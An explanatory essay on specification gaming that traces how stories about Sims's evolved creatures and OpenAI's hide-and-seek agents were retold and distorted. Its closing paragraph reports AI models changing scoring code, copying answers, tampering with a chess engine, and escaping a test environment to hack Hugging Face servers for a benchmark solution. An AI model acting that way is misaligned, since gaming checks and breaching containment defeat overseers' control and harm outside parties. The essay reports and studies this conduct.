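*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reported exploits of simulated physics by teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek against each other. The agents were simple spheres whose bodies never changed, and they learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network to earn more reward. The experiment is therefore more loosely related to Sims's contest, although the paper places it in the same tradition.

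Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes, among randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move during the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents weren't rewarded directly for using boxes or ramps, so they learned to use them only because this helped them hide or find each other. Baker and colleagues identified six stages.

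| Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Near the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later |

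The fifth strategy, known as box surfing, surprised the researchers. A seeker climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box, grabbed it and rode it to the shelter. A real person can't do this, because the box pushes back on them as hard as they push on it, so the two can't move together without an outside push. But the program moved an agent by applying a force directly to its body, even when it wasn't touching the ground. When the agent held onto the box, that force moved them both.

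The fault that allowed box surfing was in how the designers had modelled movement. The physics engine made no calculation errors, unlike the program in Sims's early swimming runs. Box surfing is still closer to a simulator exploit than a rule exploit, because it would stop working if agents had to push against the floor, even with the same scoring rule.

Baker and colleagues had expected the final stage to be locking the ramps away. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted that agents would build forts but had not foreseen box surfing. OpenAI, where most of them worked, said the six strategies included some "we did not know our environment supported".

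Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed other surprises from the project. Hiders exploited how the simulator handled contact to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers found they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The first is clearly a simulator exploit, and the second probably is too, though the description is too short to be sure. Both resemble the collision error that Sims's jumpers used.

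In rare cases, hiders also took a box and kept running with it, away from the play area. They exploited the rules this way when the designers had not set a penalty for leaving. In the published design, agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square lost 10 points, far more than the 1 point a team could earn by staying hidden for a step.

When Baker and colleagues varied the starting conditions less, fewer of the six stages appeared, and agents sometimes settled on simpler strategies. This is consistent with the idea that Sims's unchanging start encouraged fixed movements, but it is weak evidence because the agents in the two experiments learned or evolved in very different ways.

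Through competition, the hiders learned to counter box surfing by locking the boxes before the seekers could use them, without any change to the physics. This was only a partial defence, because the seekers could still exploit any box left unlocked. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

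## How the episodes were retold as specification gaming

People who retold Sims's stories usually shortened them, often dropping the details that tied an exploit to a particular run. In 1994 Sims described how he discouraged falling in the walking runs and the contest, and he warned generally about errors in the physics. By late 2026, an online encyclopedia had paired the falling walkers with the contest's sloping starting zones, in a summary that left out the cube and the opponent.

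### From a television clip to a mailing list

In December 1997 the American news programme *Nightline* showed evolving block creatures in a report on future technology. That night, Atkins (1997) described the footage in *Media update*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, which was for people interested in subjects such as mind uploading and artificial intelligence. He had missed the programmer's name but remembered an organism made of two cubes that grew more complex as it evolved to swim, until it looked rather like a sperm cell.

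This differs slightly from the 1994 papers, in which Sims began most runs with a population of randomly generated creatures rather than one simple ancestor. The programme may have shown members of one lineage in order, which would look like a single organism developing.

Less than seven hours later, Sandberg (1997) replied that the footage was probably Sims's work. Finney (1997) found it interesting but wrote that people sometimes "cook" such simulations so that a particular outcome is more or less inevitable.

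Witham answered Finney the next day that the system was pretty general, and told the story of creatures that gained momentum by clacking two parts together. The story is a reasonable reply, because a programmer who had rigged the outcome would hardly have needed his creatures to show him a bug in his own physics. But it shows only that Sims did not plan that one behaviour, and he still decided that creatures should swim, walk or jump.

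The subject line of Witham's message, "The cube-alife is Karl Sims'", almost certainly refers to the cubes in the creatures' bodies, since Atkins had not mentioned a contest. It could mislead someone searching for early accounts of the contest.

### How the contest's fix became attached to the walkers

None of the 1997 messages mentions falling. Hayles presented falling onto the cube as something that had happened. She listed Sims's contest paper as an unpublished manuscript, so she might have read a draft in which he said more.

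However, Hayles's page numbers match the published version, including page 29 for the starting zones, and her quotations follow it almost word for word. In one quotation, Sims wrote of limits that arise when human understanding and design "is required", and Hayles has "is important". This difference, which is unrelated to falling, could be a copying error or come from an earlier draft.

Her claim that Sims limited the creatures' height has some basis, because his program rejected creatures with too many parts and kept mutated values within set bounds. But he did not describe either restriction as a fix for falling.

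A later discussion on a web forum made the two sets of runs harder to tell apart. A commenter quoted Sims's sentence about stopping land creatures from gaining speed by falling over, then added from memory that the winners in the first version of the software had grown very tall and fallen "towards the target". Sims's walkers had no target, because he scored them on their speed across the ground.

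Someone in the same thread also quoted Hayles's passage about the cube and dated her essay to 1999. The passage may have seemed to confirm the commenter's memory, but it is about the contest, while the quoted sentence is about the walking runs.

The online encyclopedia's article on reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, merges the two episodes into one. According to its late-2026 version, Sims expected creatures to walk or crawl to a target, but they became tall and rigid and reached it by falling over. He then supposedly fixed the problem by making taller creatures start farther away. The tall, rigid bodies match Lehman and colleagues' account of the walkers, which the article cites, but the fix comes from the contest.

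The article and the forum comment both use the word "target". The encyclopedia's editors may have taken it from one of them or chosen it independently as a plain word for the cube.

The fix in the encyclopedia would not have worked on the walkers, because the speed a tower gains by falling flat depends on its height, not on how far it starts from a target. Starting distance matters only when the program measures how close a creature finishes to a target, as it did in the contest.

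The article also leaves out relaxation, which Sims used in both sets of runs and which helps stop simulated walkers from falling over. A reader trying to prevent falling would instead learn about a measure that doesn't help.

### What the summaries left out

Lehman and colleagues identified the runs in which creatures had fallen, twitched and struck themselves. They also reported that falling had occurred in Sims's first attempts to evolve walking, whereas Sims had given only general advice about it. Their account goes further than his 1994 papers, but Sims was one of its co-authors.

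A few weeks after that collection appeared, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) combined examples from several existing lists into one spreadsheet. Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, included only behaviour she considered clearly a hack and left out solutions that were merely poor. The spreadsheet began with 30 examples, and readers could submit more through a form. A commenter on the forum copy of *Specification gaming examples in AI* later reported that recent attention had brought in a number of new examples.

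An April 2024 copy of the spreadsheet *Specification Gaming Examples* has three entries about Sims's creatures. They describe creatures falling over to gain speed, clapping body parts together and twitching. None of the three mentions the cube, and neither do the four other entries labelled "Evolved creatures", which cover other people's work.

Each entry is only a sentence long and omits most of the setting. The clapping entry doesn't mention that the creatures were jumping, and the twitching entry doesn't mention that they were swimming. The clapping entry also says the creatures got "free energy", a phrase that Lehman and colleagues had used for Sims's swimmers. A reader of the list alone could not tell that the two exploits came from different runs.

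The spreadsheet lists each example's original source in one column and where the compiler found it in another. All three entries list Sims as the original source and link to his SIGGRAPH paper, but under the title of his film. In the second column, all three list Lehman and colleagues, and two also list the writer Janelle Shane.

The link is useful for the entry on falling, which the SIGGRAPH paper discusses. But for the clapping and twitching, the paper contains only Sims's general warning about energy leaks. The 2018 collection is the best source for both exploits.

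*Specification Gaming Examples* also has an entry called "Long legs", which is closer to the encyclopedia's story than anything Sims reported. In this example, credited to 2018 work by Ha, an agent that could change its own body grew extremely long legs, then fell forward and reached its goal. The two experiments are easy to confuse, but there is no evidence that the encyclopedia's editors did so.

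The spreadsheet soon attracted press coverage. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* described very tall creatures that reached high speeds by falling over. This is a fair summary of the walking runs, but the article opens with the current revival of artificial intelligence and doesn't name Sims or give a date, so a reader could easily take a 24-year-old experiment for a recent one.

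Another story changed much more in the press coverage. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experimenters randomized which objects were edible in each generation, and a poisonous mushroom was only an example. The program always alternated food and poison, so the networks evolved to alternate between eating and not eating, regardless of the object.

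*Specification Gaming Examples* changed the task to classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous from images. Hackaday added that the model was unreliable in the real world, although nobody in the 2018 account tried it on real mushrooms. Boing Boing compared such systems to mischievous genies and described a hypothetical system that learns from alternating pictures of mushrooms. Every retelling kept the alternating order, but little of the original experiment remained.

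Press accounts of Sims's walkers were more accurate, probably because the story is simpler. The creatures had to be fast, and tall ones fell over. The encyclopedia's version is inaccurate because it adds a fix.

### Comparing the claims with the 1994 papers

The table compares the main claims with what Sims published in 1994. A claim that goes beyond the 1994 papers may still be true, especially if it comes from the 2018 collection, which he co-wrote.

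| Claim | Source | What the 1994 papers support |
|---|---|---|
| The creatures evolved from a simple organism made of two cubes | Atkins | Most runs began with a population of random creatures |
| Creatures gained momentum by clacking two parts together | Witham | A general warning that creatures will exploit energy leaks, with no example |
| Tall creatures won the contest by falling onto the cube | Hayles | Sims took steps to prevent this, but he did not report that it had happened |
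| Sims limited how tall creatures could get | Hayles | Taller creatures had to start further from the cube |
| Walkers became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted | Lehman and colleagues | Falling can produce high speeds on land, but there is no mention of tall, rigid bodies or somersaults |
| Creatures clapped body parts together or twitched to exploit physics errors | *Specification Gaming Examples* | Only the general warning |
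| Creatures bred for speed became very tall and fell over | Hackaday | Supported for falling, but not for the creatures' height |
| Creatures reached a target by falling, and Sims made taller ones start farther away | The online encyclopedia | The walkers had no target, and the starting zones belonged to the contest |

Of the claims in the table, only the encyclopedia's describes an experiment Sims did not run. The clacking, clapping and twitching stories are much better supported than the 1994 papers alone suggest, because the 2018 collection describes similar behaviour. Hayles's version of the contest still lacks a first-hand source.

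### Different uses of the same creatures

Hayles used the stories to argue that a simulation's results depend partly on its designer. She pointed out that Sims looked for "interesting" results and tried to prevent "inelegant" ones. When the creatures did not evolve in a direction he liked, he added constraints. She concluded that any adequate account of the simulation has to include the programmer and the people watching, as well as the creatures and the computer.

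This argument requires only that Sims changed the starting conditions to discourage a strategy he disliked, which his paper confirms. Her conclusion would largely hold even if she were wrong that towers won the contest.

Hayles also offered an explanation for why people tell stories about the creatures. Audiences cheered the winners and laughed at the losers, even when they knew they were watching the output of a computer program. One competitor seemed to register the positions of the cube and its opponent at the start and then ignore them, but a viewer could still see its movements as a strategy.

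She described a study by Joan Lucariello in which young children heard about people behaving in expected and unexpected ways. In one example, a girl called Mary cries when she sees her birthday cake and pours water over the candles. The children told the most stories about the unexpected actions. One child explained that Mary was upset because her mother wouldn't let her wear the dress she wanted.

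Hayles did not apply this to the exploits, but it may help explain why people kept retelling them. A creature that wins by falling over seems to need an explanation in a way that a walking creature does not, and "it cheated" is easy to remember. The same habit could lead people to retell a design precaution as something that happened. Sims explained why he had built the starting zones, and his explanation is more vivid as a story about towers that won until he stopped them.

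Lehman and colleagues drew almost the opposite lesson from the creatures, arguing that good digital models of evolution can produce results their makers neither wanted nor expected, and so do not "blindly reflect the desires and biases of their creators". Their argument answers Finney's worry about rigged simulations more fully than Witham did in 1997.

The two positions are compatible. Sims decided to reward speed and that falling was unacceptable, but he did not decide that the first fast creatures would be tall and rigid. He therefore had a great deal of control over which results survived and much less over how the creatures first achieved them.

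Lehman and colleagues went further and described evolution as creative, using a standard definition of creativity as producing something both original and effective. A falling tower is effective at raising the score but useless as a way of walking. Most exploits are not creative by this definition if "effective" means serving the designer's purpose, but if raising the score is enough, any new exploit qualifies, even one that depends on a bug.

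They also gave an example of an exploit that proved useful. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost at once, the search produced solutions with nearly perfect scores. These solutions created forces so large that the numbers overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero.

Feldt's findings led to theories about using evolution to test software and refine its requirements. Sims had called the same approach a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, and Feldt's experience suggests that it can also be practical.

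Krakovna wanted examples to help explain a problem in AI safety. She later wrote that people who hear about a single case often reply that the designer could just close that loophole. That reply is harder to make after reading 50 cases, because even if each loophole looks obvious in hindsight, the next one is still unknown.

Sims's walkers are a weak example of her point, since relaxation seems to have solved the problem. The contest would be a better example, because Sims added a second measure there and some creatures still fell onto the cube. However, nobody has shown that towers won the contest before he added these measures.

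Krakovna also used her examples to distinguish badly designed rewards from badly implemented ones. Her distinction is close to the one between rule exploits and simulator exploits, but it concerns the reward, whereas the errors in Sims's early runs were in the physics.

Her definition covers evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning. The encyclopedia article defines reward hacking as something done by an AI trained with reinforcement learning, which strictly excludes Sims's creatures, even though the article uses them as an example. The article also includes an earlier case, from around 1983, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko gave its highest rating to a rule that did nothing but take credit for what other rules had achieved.

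### What a collection of anecdotes can show

A collection of surprising stories cannot show how often surprises happen, because a researcher whose creatures had simply learned to walk would have had no reason to contribute. Lehman and colleagues also chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection.

The 32 stories come from more than 50 researchers, but the paper does not give the number of runs behind them. If 50 researchers had each done 10 runs, 32 surprises would be about 6% of all runs, and with 1,000 runs each, about 0.06%. Some of the stories do not involve cheating and instead describe solutions that were better than expected or that resembled adaptations in nature.

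The selection can also omit exploits. Lehman and colleagues pointed out that researchers usually treat exploits as obstacles, so they fix the bug or change the experiment and leave the episode out of the published paper. An exploit that adds only a little to the score may go unnoticed. The collection could therefore make exploits seem more or less common than they are.

Humour probably affects which stories people keep retelling. Krakovna thought her list appealed to people partly because they enjoyed reading about AI systems cheating, and she had seen many of them post their favourite examples. A story about a creature falling on its face is easier to pass on than one about a small error in a fitness function, even if the small error is more typical.

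Lehman and colleagues sometimes claimed more than their method could support. They wrote that the variety of their anecdotes shows "how common and widespread such surprising results are in practice". The collection supports "widespread", because it includes cases from lens design, program repair, geophysics and video games. To show that such results are common, they would also have needed to count the runs in which nothing surprising happened.

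They also judged that the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. This is plausible, and many of them had long experience in the field, but their judgment was not based on measurement.

One defence of such collections is that a single reliable case is enough to show that something can happen. Sims's falling walkers disprove the claim that a program can succeed only in the way its designer intended, even if they appeared in only one run.

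One of Krakovna's readers valued the list because it supplied real cases with sources. When explaining AI risk, the reader often had to make up an example and could not be sure that anything like it had really happened, which weakened the explanation. The errors matter for the same reason, since someone who repeats the encyclopedia's version and then looks it up in Sims's papers will not find that experiment.

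First-hand accounts from several experiments can also show which exploits tend to recur. Sims's walkers, Krcah's jumpers and Ha's long-legged agent all gained from falling, although their tasks differed and Ha's agent was trained by reinforcement learning. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists several creatures that exploited faults in simulated contact or collisions. In one example from 2019, creatures clipped one leg into another and slid along the ground without walking.

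This recurrence suggests general causes. Tall bodies are easy to produce, and collisions are hard to simulate accurately. A designer can act on this without knowing exactly how often the exploits recur, for example by checking what a stiff tower would score before starting a run.

However, the cases are not all independent. Krcah and Cheney both built on Sims's work, so their experiments may have shared some of the conditions that made his exploits possible. The two collections also overlap. At least 12 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* came from Lehman and colleagues, so a story that appears in both may come from a single firsthand account.

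To estimate how often exploits occur, an experimenter would have to define in advance what counts as one, carry out many runs and inspect them all, including those that seemed to go well. The result would apply only to that task and simulator. A rate for block creatures that learn to walk would be of little help in estimating how often a language model cheats on a programming test.

Researchers have also looked for specification gaming in current AI models. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models had changed scoring code and copied existing answers in software tasks. The same year, Palisade Research asked reasoning models to beat a stronger chess opponent, and some tried to delete or modify the opponent's chess engine. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company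 that hosts AI models. According to the online encyclopedia's article on reward hacking, they did so to retrieve the solution to one test in a benchmark called ExploitGym. These cases don't establish how often current models game specifications, but they are far more relevant to those models than what Sims's creatures did in 1994.
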